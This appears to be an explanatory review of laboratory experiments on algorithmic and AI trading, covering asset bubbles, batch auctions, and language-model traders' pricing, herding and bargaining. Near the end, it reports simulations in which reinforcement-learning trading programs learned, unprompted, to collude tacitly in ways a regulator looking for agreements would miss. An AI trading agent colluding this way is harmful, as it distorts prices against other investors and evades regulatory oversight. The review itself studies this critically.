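| Use of algorithms | Sessions | Average mispricing | Absolute mispricing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 117 | 179 |
| Free to start and stop | 7 | 84 | 172 |
| Voluntary, no stopping | 3 | 57 | 209 |
| Compulsory, no stopping | 3 | 81 | 161 |

None of the differences between the four versions is statistically significant. In all of them, the price typically started below fundamental value, reached it around period 5, rose furthest above it around period 10 and came back down by the end.

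Absolute mispricing, which doesn't let underpricing and overpricing cancel out, did not consistently improve with algorithms. Average mispricing was closer to zero, but only because the share was more underpriced in the early periods, which offset some of the later overpricing.

One likely reason for the result is that people didn't have to set their algorithms to the fundamental value. A trader who expects others to overpay can launch an algorithm that also overpays, and hope to resell the shares later. Traders who plan ahead still don't know what others will do. Comparing the prices people gave their algorithms with the fundamental value would show how many speculated this way.

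### What can four manual sessions rule out?

The experiment does show that access to algorithms doesn't eliminate bubbles. The researchers know the asset's fundamental value, so they can see bubbles directly, without relying on the manual sessions.

It is much less certain whether algorithms make bubbles somewhat smaller or larger. With 4 manual sessions and 13 others, a standard test has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.7 times the typical variation between sessions. The comparison is even weaker for voluntary algorithms that nobody could stop, because there were only three such sessions. Even if all three had had smaller bubbles than all four manual sessions, a rank-based test would have given a p-value of 0.057, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

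The researchers' regression treats each of the 255 periods as a separate observation. But a share that is overpriced in one period is usually overpriced in the next, so the estimates look more precise than they are. Even without correcting for this, the estimates are compatible with letting people start and stop algorithms freely having any effect from a 24 percent reduction in absolute mispricing to a 16 percent increase.

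Asparouhova and colleagues ran only four manual sessions because earlier studies had shown that people produce bubbles in this market. Those studies give good reason to expect a bubble, but they are a weaker guide to how large it should be with these subjects. All the manual sessions took place at Monash University in September 2017. Every session with algorithms took place either at the University of Melbourne or at least five years later, so differences between the groups of students could have hidden a moderate effect of the algorithms or created the appearance of one.

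### Did people want to use algorithms?

People are often reluctant to rely on an algorithm even when it outperforms them, a tendency known as algorithm aversion. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) takes this tendency as one of its starting points in studying whether people adopt algorithms to set prices. The traders in Australia showed little sign of algorithm aversion. Between two thirds and four fifths of all trades involved at least one algorithm, and about half of all trades matched a manual order with an algorithm's order. About 40 percent of the algorithms people launched were takers.

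People who could stop their algorithms did so often. In an average period they launched 11.2 algorithms and stopped 9.4. The paper gives the share stopped as about a third, but that figure seems to come from dividing by the number of orders the algorithms sent instead of the number of algorithms.

Profits had little to do with these choices. People who had used an algorithm in one period were much more likely to use one in the next, whether or not they had made money. People also launched more takers after periods with more mispricing. The researchers suggest that they did this to hide their intentions, since other traders can't see a taker's price until the taker trades.

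### Sudden price jumps

According to the paper's abstract, flash crashes and price surges were significantly more frequent in early trading when people had algorithms, but the evidence for this is weaker than the abstract suggests.

Asparouhova and colleagues counted a crash or surge whenever the price changed by more than two standard deviations from one trade to the next. A single odd trade can meet this definition, which is much looser than the one Neil Johnson and colleagues used for stock prices. The sessions with algorithms had many such jumps in the first period. But in the regression, only compulsory use of algorithms led to significantly more jumps than manual trading. The regression estimates one difference for all 15 periods, so it doesn't directly test whether algorithms caused more jumps early on.

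Compulsory use may have led to more jumps partly because it led to more trading, an average of 45 trades per period compared with 34 in the manual sessions. If price changes follow a bell curve, about one in 20 will be larger than two standard deviations however calm the market is, so a third more trades should produce about a third more jumps. When the researchers analysed individual trades, they found that compulsory use had no significant effect on the chance that a trade was a jump.

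They attribute the early jumps to miscoordination, meaning that people launched algorithms without knowing what the others would choose, so the algorithms' prices didn't fit together. Suppose one person's algorithm offers shares at $4.50 and the next cheapest offer is $7.00. Buyers pay $4.50 until the algorithm's owner stops it, and then the next buyer pays $7.00, although nothing about the share has changed.

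The main example is the first session in which people could start and stop algorithms freely. They launched 35 algorithms in the first period, but only five were running at any one time, because people kept stopping and replacing them while the price swung widely. After period 5, people launched only 10 to 15 algorithms per period.

This is a plausible account of that session, but it doesn't explain the regression result. Jumps were significantly more frequent in the compulsory version, where nobody could stop an algorithm during a period, so rapid switching can't be the cause. The algorithms' prices may still have clashed if the penalty rushed people into poor choices. Giving everyone more time, or suggesting a common starting price, would help to test this.

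Bid–ask spreads were wider with algorithms until about period 10, which offers some support for the idea that people were unsure about each other. Asparouhova and colleagues had predicted wider spreads early on, because people who don't yet know how others will trade tend to give their algorithms cautious prices, with a large gap between bid and ask.

Manual orders may have softened the crashes. The odds that a trade was a sudden fall were about 65 percent lower when it involved a manual order. But the odds of a sudden rise were roughly twice as high when a small manual order accepted a waiting offer. People chose when to trade by hand, so these figures don't show that manual trading caused either difference.

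### Who earned more?

In this market, algorithms could redistribute a group's earnings but couldn't raise the total. Earnings were slightly more unequal in the sessions with algorithms, but not significantly so.

Neither the number of algorithms a person launched nor the share of trading they left to algorithms was related to earnings on its own. When the researchers considered both together, each additional launch was associated with earnings 1.78 higher, and each additional percentage point of trading by algorithm was associated with earnings 1.44 lower. The people who earned the most therefore launched algorithms often but still did much of their trading by hand.

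The paper gives these amounts in cents, but the unit is probably experimental dollars. Earnings averaged about $250 and typically varied by $70 among the 90 people, so effects measured in cents would be trivial and could hardly have been statistically significant. If the unit is experimental dollars, someone who did 50 percentage points more of their trading by algorithm would have earned $72 less.

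Combining the two methods may not be what makes a trader richer. The researchers point out that people who can tell when to launch an algorithm may simply be better traders who would also do well by hand. Launching more takers, which resemble the sniper that won the Santa Fe tournament, made no significant difference to earnings.

### Algorithms that calculate the right price

The traders in the bubble market had to decide what price to give their algorithms. *For Better or For Worse* (Asparouhova, Cai and colleagues, 2022) tested algorithms that worked out the price for their owners.

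Seventy-two people took part in six online sessions. They all held two stocks, A and B, but could trade only A. A formula paid them more for a balanced portfolio, and about half of them started with too many shares of A while the others started with too few. Trade could therefore benefit both sides, as in a market with induced values. In the first two rounds, one more share of A was worth

value = 1.32 − 0.004 × (shares of A already held)

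A person with no shares of A valued the first one at 1.32, while a person with 160 valued one more at 0.68. If each ended up with 80, both would value one more share at 1.00 and neither could gain by trading further.

People traded by hand in these two rounds. In the next eight, they could also launch one algorithm per round, which they couldn't stop. They chose its spread and whether it would be a maker or a taker. After each trade, the algorithm recalculated how much a share was worth to the person who launched it. It bought only at least half the spread below that value and sold only at least half the spread above it, so none of its trades could make that person worse off.

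On average, 82 percent of people launched an algorithm each round. The traders realised 55 percent of the possible gains in the manual rounds and 84 percent in those with algorithms. The number of shares traded was about right in both, but in the manual rounds more people both bought and sold, and many shares didn't end up with the people who needed them. The algorithms made only worthwhile trades, much like Gode and Sunder's random traders.

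However, the manual rounds always came first, so practice could explain part of the improvement. The starting portfolios also changed between rounds. A group that traded by hand in all ten rounds would have shown how much people improve without algorithms.

The paper also concludes that the weakest traders benefited most. The table groups people into thirds by how well they did in the manual rounds and shows what share of their equilibrium gains they earned.

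| Performance in manual rounds | Manual rounds | Rounds with algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | 5% | 74% |
| Middle third | 54% | 81% |
| Highest third | 108% | 98% |

The gap between the weakest and strongest traders would have narrowed somewhat even without algorithms. Two rounds are a short test, so the lowest third must include people who were unlucky or still confused, and the highest third people who were lucky. Both groups would probably have moved toward the average in later rounds. This movement can't explain why the average rose, but it exaggerates how much more the weakest traders gained than the others.

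People choosing among these algorithms also faced a coordination problem. If everyone on both sides launches a taker, no algorithm posts an offer and none can trade. In the simplest case, with one buyer, one seller and no manual trading, theory predicts that one launches a maker with a wide spread and the other a taker with the narrowest spread possible. The maker then earns twice as much as the taker. Only half of the worthwhile trades take place, so a quarter of the possible gains are lost.

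Theory doesn't determine whether buyers or sellers should be the makers, and subjects on both sides launched a mix of makers and takers. Most kept the role they had chosen in the previous round. Prices moved back and forth between the two sides' valuations more than in the manual rounds. But makers' spreads averaged only 0.17, compared with 0.15 for takers, so people demanded much less than theory predicts and more of the worthwhile trades took place.

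### Paying to be first

When people run their own algorithms, they may also spend money to be faster than everyone else. *Experiments in High-Frequency Trading* (Aldrich and López Vargas, 2019) studied this in 24 markets with six people each. Everyone could see what the share was worth, and this value jumped at random times. Simulated investors arrived at random and bought or sold at the best available price. Traders' positions closed immediately at the current value, so they saw their profit or loss at once.

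Each subject traded only through an algorithm, which they could set at any moment to be a maker or a sniper, or to stay out of the market. A maker posted a bid and an ask at equal distances from the share's value and earned half the spread whenever an investor traded with it. When the value jumped, a sniper tried to trade against a maker's stale orders before the maker could update them. If it succeeded, it gained what the maker lost. Messages to the exchange normally took half a second, but subjects could cut this to a tenth of a second by paying a fee for every second of trading.

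Half of the markets were continuous. For these, a model by the economist Eric Budish and colleagues predicts one maker and five snipers, all of whom pay for speed. They pay because a slow sniper would never reach an offer first, and a slow maker could never escape a fast sniper. But once everyone is fast, each trader has the same chance of being first as when everyone was slow, so their spending on speed achieves nothing.

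In the model, the investors pay for this race through the spread:

investors per second × half the spread = number of traders × cost of speed per second

In the calmest version of the experiment, an investor arrived every three seconds on average and the predicted spread was 0.324, so the left side is about 0.054. Speed cost each trader 0.01 per second, so this income could cover that cost for 5.4 fast traders.

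### How batching removes the reward for speed

The other half of the markets used frequent batch auctions. The exchange collected orders for three seconds and then carried out all possible trades at a single price, so an order was not supposed to gain priority by arriving earlier in the batch.

Suppose the value jumps one second into a three-second batch. Even a slow maker's new offer arrives half a second later, well before the auction, so there is nothing left to snipe. Speed matters only if the jump comes near the end of the batch. If it comes 0.3 seconds before the auction, a fast sniper's order arrives in time but a slow maker's update doesn't. A fast trader has this advantage for 0.4 seconds of each batch, or about 13 percent of the time, whereas in a continuous market the advantage exists at every jump.

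Aldrich and López Vargas compared continuous trading with batch auctions in three kinds of market. In the volatile markets, the value jumped about once per second, four times as often as in the calm ones. Each cell shows the result for continuous trading first, then for batch auctions.

| Market | Snipers | Makers | Traders paying for speed | Best spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 31% → 21% | 54% → 78% | 56% → 20% | 0.23 → 0.10 |
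| Volatile, few investors | 58% → 15% | 30% → 79% | 69% → 32% | 0.68 → 0.18 |
| Volatile, many investors | 50% → 14% | 40% → 73% | 69% → 21% | 0.71 → 0.15 |

Batching cut the share of people paying for speed by more than half in all three kinds of market. It also greatly reduced sniping in the volatile markets, but the evidence for a reduction in the calm market is weak because the difference is only about twice its standard error. Investors paid a narrower spread under batching, and prices stayed closer to the share's value.

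The model predicts that nobody will snipe or pay for speed in batch auctions, but only if speed costs more than a fast sniper can expect to gain from slow makers. The experiment didn't meet this condition. In the volatile markets, the average jump was about 0.4, so the expected gain was roughly 0.13 × 0.4 = 0.05 per second, while speed cost only 0.01 or 0.02, so it isn't surprising that some people kept paying for it. Longer batches would make speed less valuable.

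Continuous trading also made it harder for people to coordinate. The model requires exactly one maker but doesn't determine who that should be. People changed roles at least twice as often as in batch auctions, and sometimes everyone was a sniper at once, which left the investors with nobody to trade with. As a result, 2.6 percent of investors' orders went unfilled, compared with 0.1 percent in batch auctions.

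Two programming mistakes affected the comparison between batch auctions and continuous markets. In batch auctions, the screen showed how many people had chosen each role and paid for speed, while in continuous markets people saw this only between periods. This difference may have made it easier to coordinate in batch auctions. The software also gave priority to the earlier of two orders at the same price within a batch, which rewarded speed. Without this mistake, batching might have reduced spending on speed even more.

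Bao and colleagues mention batch auctions and speed bumps, which slow down orders, as options for regulators if algorithmic trading proves harmful to society. The experiment supports batching as a way to reduce wasteful spending on speed, but it doesn't measure the possible harms of batching. The simulated investors lost nothing by waiting up to three seconds for a trade, but a real investor who needs to sell while prices are falling might lose money by waiting.

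## Do traders built on modern AI behave like people or like the older algorithms?

The algorithms described so far followed short sets of rules written by programmers, but researchers have recently begun to test traders built on modern AI. A reinforcement-learning trader starts without a strategy and learns one by trial and error from the profits it makes. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, learns to produce text by training on vast amounts of human writing. It trades by reading a description of the market and replying with an order.

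No published experiment appears to have had people and language models trade in the same market, and *Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) lists such markets as an open question. The evidence below therefore compares human markets with separate, machine-only markets. It can show whether a language model prices a share as people do, but not which would earn more if they traded with each other.

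The study closest to a shared market is *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026), in which people and trained artificial agents bet on whether published findings would hold up when repeated. The paper does not describe the agents as language models. The agents could only buy, while people could also sell, and the system always processed the agents' orders first, so any difference in earnings would partly reflect these rules. In a simpler number-guessing game summarised in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), people chose numbers closer to the theoretical equilibrium when playing against language models than when playing against other people.

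Most of the language models in these studies, such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, date from 2024 and 2025. The newest are GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, from early 2026. Developers have since released stronger models, which may trade differently.

### Prices close to fundamental value

In *LLM TRADING*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) gave language models and people the same asset market. Each trader started with four shares and 100 in cash. A share paid 0.40 or 1.00 per period with equal chance, and cash earned 5 percent interest. After 30 periods, the experimenters bought back every share for 14.

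The fundamental value stays at 14 because 14 in cash earns 14 × 0.05 = 0.70 per period, which equals the average dividend. This removes a source of error in the 1988 design, where subjects can overlook that the value declines. Trading took place in a call market, with a single price in each period.

Each machine market had 20 copies of one model, and each of the six models traded in three markets. The models wrote notes about their plans and insights, which they could read in the next period. The researchers also ran 19 markets with people, who were Caltech students and staff or online participants. The table gives the typical pricing error in units of cash, calculated as the square root of the average squared difference between the price and 14.

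| Traders | Typical error | Price pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 | Close to 14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | Close to 14 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.8 | Well below 14, then a recovery |
| Mistral Large 24.11 | 2.4 | Small bubble, then a fall below 14 |
| Grok-2 | 4.2 | Bubble and crash |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.1 | Steady rise without a crash |
| People | 20.7 | Large bubbles |

The human figure describes the average price across markets. Averaging smooths out bubbles that peak at different times, so a typical human market was probably even further from 14.

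Henning and colleagues conclude that language models are "textbook-rational" and that researchers shouldn't use them in place of human subjects. The table supports the second conclusion better than the first, because three of the six models produced price patterns that Henning and colleagues classified as human-like, though with much smaller errors.

They also conclude that language models' strategies vary less than people's, because the models' final portfolios had similar values. But the accurate prices partly explain that similarity. If every trade takes place at 14, buyers and sellers expect to end up equally rich whatever their strategies. Comparing the orders traders placed would be a better test of how much their strategies vary.

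In three more markets, all six models traded together, with four copies of each. Prices stayed near 14 in two of these markets, and a bubble formed in the third. A trader who never bought or sold would have finished with, on average, 156 × 1.05³⁰, or about 674. The models' average portfolios ranged from 669 for Grok-2 to 690 for Mistral Large, so no model gained much at the others' expense.

### Why did other markets produce bubbles?

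Ouyang and Sui used the same asset, starting portfolio and method of setting the price, but ran the market for 20 periods and tested 14 models. Six models had typical errors below 1, and another six had errors above 4. The two largest errors were 10.7 for Llama 3.1 70B and 10.3 for GPT-4o mini.

Much of the disagreement between the two studies therefore comes from the choice of models. Even an update to a model can change the result completely. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, had an error of only 0.2. But the choice of models doesn't explain all of the disagreement, because two models took part in both studies and did much worse in the second.

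| Model | Typical error, Henning and colleagues | Typical error, Ouyang and Sui |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | 5.3 |

The most obvious difference between the instructions should have had the opposite effect. Ouyang and Sui told the models to be rational and told them that the share was always worth exactly 14. Henning and colleagues explained the dividends, interest and final payment but left the models to work out the value.

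Other differences could have made bubbles more likely in Ouyang and Sui's markets. Their models saw only the last three periods of market history, which may have drawn attention to the latest trend. The models could also offer any positive price, whereas Henning and colleagues set a minimum and maximum price for each period. For human subjects, these limits were 20 percent below and above the last price. Henning and colleagues also warned the models twice that shares bought for more than 14 near the end might bring in only 14. Nobody has varied these features one at a time, so we can't tell which mattered.

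Ouyang and Sui did show that wording can have a large effect. They tested 20 patterns of reasoning, such as following trends, by adding an instruction that encouraged or discouraged one of them. Without an added instruction, the average price was 17.0. Encouraging the belief that "this time is different" raised it to 22.5, while telling the models to rely on fundamental value instead of past trends lowered it to 14.7. The paper's text describes these numbers as scores for the models' reasoning, but they must be prices, because those scores run from 0 to 1 and the number without an added instruction is the same for all 20 patterns.

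Ouyang and Sui therefore suggest that regulators could require stabilising instructions in commercial trading programs. In the experiment, every trader had the same instruction, but on an exchange, a firm that expects others to follow trends might earn more by ignoring the requirement, and a regulator would struggle to notice. Ouyang and Sui also acknowledge that many commercial systems rely on reinforcement learning or extra training, which a written instruction may not override.

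### Do language models make human mistakes?

In Ouyang and Sui's data, the models most clearly resemble people when they extrapolate, meaning they expect recent price changes to continue. After the price rose 10 percent, the models' forecasts of the return over the next ten periods were 4 to 6 percentage points higher. Because the fundamental value was constant, a rise above 14 was a reason to expect a fall.

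The models also acted on their forecasts more consistently than human investors do in surveys. Ouyang and Sui plausibly suggest that this is because a language model bases each new piece of text on what it has just written. After writing down a high forecast, a model is therefore likely to place a buy order.

Extrapolation and consistent action can together contribute to a bubble. The price tended to rise after periods in which bids exceeded offers, as it did in the 1988 experiments with people.

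The evidence is weaker that models show the disposition effect, the human tendency to sell shares that have gained value and keep those that have lost value. Ouyang and Sui found that a model was 5 percentage points more likely to be a net seller when the price was above what it had paid on average. But they treated the four initial shares as if the model had bought them for 14. For a model that had bought no others, a "gain" meant only that the share was overpriced, and selling an overpriced share is sensible. Adjusting for the models' forecasts in the same analysis reduced the effect to 1.6 points but doesn't solve this problem.

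Ouyang and Sui did not run any markets with human traders. Even their worst model had only about half the typical error of the people in Henning and colleagues' experiment, although those people traded for ten more periods. The two studies are therefore consistent with language models making some of the same mistakes as people, but to a smaller degree.

### Markets where forecasts set the price

In another kind of laboratory market, subjects only forecast the price, and a formula determines the trades. In markets with negative feedback, high forecasts lower the price, as when farmers who expect a high price plant more and cause a glut. In markets with positive feedback, high forecasts raise the price, as when investors who expect a rise buy shares.

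del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, put language models into both kinds of market. According to a later paper by the same researchers and others, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 responded differently to the two kinds of feedback, but their forecasts varied less than people's. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, add that the models' expectations were not strictly rational.

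The later paper, *Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026), compares fifteen newer models with people in a positive-feedback market. Six traders forecast the price for 50 periods and earned more the closer they came. The price was

price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05

where 3 is the average dividend and 5 percent the interest rate. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 63/1.05 = 60, which is the fundamental value. If everyone forecasts 100, the price is 98.1, so even a badly wrong forecast almost comes true. Forecasts could not exceed 1,000, which traders learned only if they tried to go higher.

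Saxena and colleagues defined a bubble as a price that stayed above 300 for at least three periods. Seven models neither formed bubbles nor forecast in a fully rational way. The table shows the other eight models and the people.

| Traders | Markets with a bubble | Average highest price |
|---|---|---|
| People | 5 of 6 | 790 |
| OLMO3-7B-Think | 17 of 17 | 954 |
| Qwen3-14B | 20 of 20 | 919 |
| o3-mini | 6 of 6 | 913 |
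| o3 | 6 of 6 | 810 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6 of 15 | 428 |
| GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash | 0 of 18 | 60 to 61 |

Unlike in Henning and colleagues' market, several models produced bubbles as large as people's, but the bubbles had a different shape. In human markets, they took about 16 periods to peak and about 3 to lose half their height. With Qwen3-14B, they peaked in about 7 periods and took almost 9 to fall by half.

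Saxena and colleagues suggest that models of intermediate capability produce the bubbles because they can recognise and continue an accelerating trend but don't anchor their forecasts to the fundamental value. To test this, they switched off Qwen3-14B's step-by-step reasoning, and the bubbles disappeared. But capability can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI's o3, a full-size reasoning model, formed a bubble every time, while the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash never did.

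### The same model in different company

A model that prices correctly among its own copies may not do so among other traders. Saxena and colleagues ran 50 markets with six different models, only two of which formed bubbles when trading with their own copies. Bubbles appeared in about half of these mixed markets, sometimes after a long calm. If the two models that tended to forecast 60 had kept doing so, the pricing formula would have limited the price to about 657. Prices went well above that, so these models must have raised their forecasts too.

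The researchers placed one Gemini 3 Flash or one GPT-5 Mini with five copies of Qwen3-14B. Both newcomers began by forecasting 60, earned less than they could have, and then switched to following the trend. GPT-5 Mini gradually gave the trend more weight. Gemini 3 Flash soon began to predict the others' forecasts and base its own on them.

| Sixth trader | Its average earnings per period | Average earnings of the Qwen3-14B traders |
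|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 536 | 388 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 320 | 406 |

Gemini 3 Flash earned more than the traders around it but made price swings larger, while GPT-5 Mini made them smaller.

The best reasoners in Akiyama and colleagues' experiment likewise expected prices near fundamental value only when they faced predictable algorithms. Language models' accurate pricing when they trade only with each other is therefore weak evidence that they would stabilise a market that includes people, because a capable model has a financial reason to follow a bubble that people start.

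The ZIP traders in earlier experiments also adapted, but only by adjusting their profit margins to recent prices. They could not switch strategies or predict what a particular group of traders would do.

### Do language models follow the crowd?

Bubbles can also grow through herding, in which investors copy others against their own information. Hansen and Lee, economists in the US Federal Reserve system, repeated Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino's 2009 herding experiment, replacing the original 32 financial professionals with language models.

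Suppose a share is equally likely to be worth 100 or 0, and each trader receives a private hint that is right 70 percent of the time. The first trader's hint says 100, so that trader values the share at 70 and buys it at 50. If the price then rises to 70, it already reflects that hint. The next trader's hint says 0, which cancels out the first, so the share is worth 50 on average and the second trader should sell rather than copy the first.

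Now suppose two traders with good hints have bought, but the price has risen only to 55. A third trader with a bad hint should value the share at 70, because the bad hint cancels one good hint and leaves the other. This trader should buy, even though the bad hint alone would be a reason to sell.

Hansen and Lee tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro, and averaged the results. In different versions of the experiment, the models based 61 to 97 percent of their decisions on their private information, compared with 46 to 51 percent for the professionals. In 0 to 9 percent of decisions, the models ignored that information because of earlier trades, compared with about 20 percent for the professionals. When the models did this, they traded against the trend.

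In the last example, a decision based on private information loses money, even though Hansen and Lee call such decisions rational. The models relied too much on their own private information and sometimes missed a profitable chance to learn from others. Given guidance on how to maximise profit, they took earlier trades into account where this was profitable, but still tended not to herd.

The result appears to conflict with the extrapolation that Ouyang and Sui found, but the two tasks differ. Traders in the herding experiment each have a private hint, while traders in Ouyang and Sui's market all have the same information, and only the price history changes each period. A language model may resist trends when it has a private hint and follow them when it doesn't.

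Hansen and Lee also changed the colours used as hints. The models did about as well as before when green meant a share was probably valuable and red meant it was probably worthless. When they swapped the two colours, the models made very few rational decisions, even though the instructions explained what each colour meant. An older trading algorithm would not have reacted to the name of a signal. The professionals were never tested with the swapped colours, so we don't know how much the swap would have confused people.

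### Language models in Smith's first market

All the experiments above concern assets whose value is uncertain or depends on resale. Traders face a simpler problem in a double auction with induced values, and both people and older algorithms usually solve it well. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) recreated Smith's first test, in which theory predicts six trades at $2.00.

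In each of five rounds, the program called on traders at random, up to 300 times. A trader could improve on the best offer on its own side, accept the best offer on the other side, or do nothing. Each model traded with copies of itself in ten separate runs. In the table, α is Smith's measure of how far prices are from equilibrium.

| Traders | α, first → last round | Trades per round | Efficiency |
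|---|---|---|---|
| People (Smith) | 11.8% → 3.5% | 5 to 7 | Not reported |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 27.6% → 11.7% | 5.5 to 6.2 | 79 to 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% → 28.1% | 3.3 to 5.4 | 58 to 83% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% → 15.6% | 2.2 to 3.8 | 36 to 67% |

Only the traders built on GPT-5.4 mini, the smallest of the three models, moved steadily toward equilibrium. GPT-5.4 did worst because its traders hardly ever accepted an offer. They usually improved on the best price by one cent and waited for the gap between bids and asks to close. If the best bid is $1.00 and the best ask is $3.00, closing the gap takes 200 steps, two thirds of the round. The two most valuable trades together provide only 60 percent of the possible surplus, so a market with so few trades can't be efficient.

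Gode and Sunder's random traders reached about 99 percent efficiency in a similar auction. They had no strategy, but they also did not hold out for better prices. The fast ZIP traders in Peng and colleagues' experiment had the opposite problem from GPT-5.4 and lost money by conceding too quickly to people who were slow to respond. GPT-5.4's approach might earn a good price from an impatient person, but it missed most of the possible gains when it traded with copies of itself.

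The time limit probably explains part of the result. Struski and colleagues acknowledge that more turns would have allowed more trades. The instructions also mentioned a cap on orders without saying what it was, and the human benchmark is a single classroom session from the 1950s. But GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro traded more under the same limit, and Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted offers about 50 cents away from the best price on its own side.

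GPT-5.4 mini also behaved differently as a buyer and as a seller, although the two roles were mirror images. Over 90 percent of its improvements as a seller were one cent, while nearly 40 percent of those as a buyer were larger than 25 cents. A fixed rule such as ZIP treats the two roles alike. Language models may have learned different habits for buying and selling from human writing, but the experiment doesn't test this.

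### Bargaining for coloured chips

Groups can get similar results by trading in different ways. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind and several universities, showed this in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, an experiment with people, language models and Bayesian agents. Bayesian agents are programs that update their estimates of what the other players want. Three players each received ten chips of every colour. A green chip was worth $0.50 to everyone, and each player had a private value between $0.10 and $1.00 for every other colour.

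Players took turns proposing a trade, such as two blue chips for three green ones, and the other two accepted or rejected it. If both accepted, the program picked one of them at random to make the trade. Each game had nine proposals. The 216 human subjects earned in cash any increase in the value of their chips. The researchers ran the same games with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the Bayesian agents.

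The Bayesian agents learned from every reply. For example, if a player refused to give one green chip for one blue chip, a blue chip was probably worth less than $0.50 to that player, so the agent ruled out higher values. It then proposed the trade with the highest expected profit for itself.

Qian and colleagues compared each group's total gain with the most the players could have gained without leaving anyone worse off. The Bayesian agents reached 74 to 80 percent of this maximum. In the three-colour version, GPT-4o reached 62 percent and people 59 percent, while Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse.

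GPT-4o's proposals were generous to the other player, who usually accepted. People proposed trades that looked fairer, but other players rejected them more often. The Bayesian agents asked for the most and were often refused, yet they gained the most overall.

Each of the three types played only with its own kind. GPT-4o's generosity didn't reduce its group's total earnings, because what one copy gave away another received. In a mixed game, a person or a Bayesian agent could accept those concessions without making any in return. GPT-4o might then earn much less than people, even though the two did about equally well in their own groups. In Peng and colleagues' experiment, how well the fast ZIP traders did also depended on the mix of traders.

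### Can trading programs learn to collude?

In 2025, Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated markets in which reinforcement-learning programs traded on private information about a share's value. According to Hansen and Lee, the programs coordinated their trading and earned more than they would have by competing. Nobody had told them to coordinate, and they could not communicate.

A simplified example shows what there is to gain. Suppose two traders know that a share is worth 10 more than its current price, and each unit they buy raises the price by 1. If they buy *x* and *y* units, the first trader earns

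profit = *x* × (10 − *x* − *y*)

| Behaviour | Units bought by each | Profit of each | Remaining pricing error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 3.33 | 11.1 | 3.3 |
| Both hold back | 2.5 | 12.5 | 5.0 |

Both traders earn more if they both trade less, but the price then reflects less of what they know. Each also has an incentive to cheat by trading more. If one buys 3.75 units while the other buys 2.5, the first earns 14.1 and the second 9.4.

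The programs avoided cheating in two ways. One was a price-trigger strategy, in which each program holds back until the price moves further than it should if both are holding back, and then competes for a while. In the example, a program that cheats gains an extra 1.6 once but loses 1.4 in each later period of competition, so two such periods are enough to make cheating unprofitable. This works only if each program can infer from the price what the other did. When many other people's trades also move the price, a program can't distinguish cheating from chance.

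The other route results from a flaw in how the programs learn and needs no threat. Suppose a program tries buying a large amount and, by bad luck, loses money because of other people's trades. It then rates large purchases as bad and stops making them, so it never gets the results that would correct the rating. Small purchases lose less when luck is bad, so the program is less likely to stop making them. If all the programs learn this way, they all become too cautious, and each earns more because the others hold back.

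A regulator who looks for agreements or threats would miss the second route, which involves neither. High profits don't prove collusion either. Struski and colleagues point out that language models often fail to reach the equilibrium price in an ordinary market, so prices above equilibrium may only show that the models trade badly.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji's result comes from simulated markets without human subjects. People trading alongside such programs might compete away the extra profit by buying more when the programs hold back, but only if they had similar information about the share's value and noticed that the price was still too low.

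## How far do the results apply to other mixtures of people and AI agents?

People now deal with algorithms in many settings besides financial markets. Online shops use software to set prices, and AI agents book appointments and run computing jobs for their users. The methods of the trading experiments are easier to apply to these settings than the findings are.

### What exchange records miss

In a laboratory market, the experimenter knows the correct price or allocation and can log every program that anyone launches. The experimenter can also give each algorithm a human counterpart with the same values, and can vary whether an algorithm is present separately from whether its presence is announced. Two findings by Asparouhova and colleagues show why knowing the correct answer and having a complete log are useful.

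Without a known value to compare prices with, researchers who study real exchanges often use a variance ratio test. If a share's price already reflects everything traders know, its next change should be unpredictable. Unpredictable changes add up in a simple way: their variance over two trades is twice their variance over one. The test therefore calculates

variance ratio = variance of changes over *q* trades / (*q* × variance of changes over one trade)

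and researchers read a result near 1 as a sign of accurate prices. Asparouhova and colleagues tried such tests on their own bubble market, where they knew the fundamental value, and the tests led to the wrong conclusion about mispricing.

Two invented examples show how this can happen. Suppose a share worth $4 trades at $8, and each trade then moves the price 10 cents up or down at random. The variance ratio is 1, although the price is about twice what it should be. Now suppose the price jumps at random between $3.95 and $4.05. The ratio over two trades is 0.5, which looks worse, although the price is never more than 5 cents off. The test detects predictable changes, and a price can be badly wrong without changing predictably. Field studies that conclude algorithms make prices more accurate commonly rely on such tests. The result from one laboratory market makes that conclusion less secure,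 though it doesn't prove the studies wrong.

The log matters because exchange records miss algorithms that wait without trading. Asparouhova and colleagues found that 40 percent of the algorithms their subjects launched were takers. They contrast this with a 2013 field study by Menkveld, in which takers initiated only one in five of the trades that involved algorithms. The first figure is a share of launches and the second is a share of trades, so the gap between them doesn't measure how many takers field researchers overlook. Still, many waiting takers could start trading simultaneously in a crisis, and no one could have seen them in past trading data. The same problem arises with any agent that acts only under certain conditions, such as a shopping agent that buys when a price falls below a limit.

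### Students, simple programs and few markets

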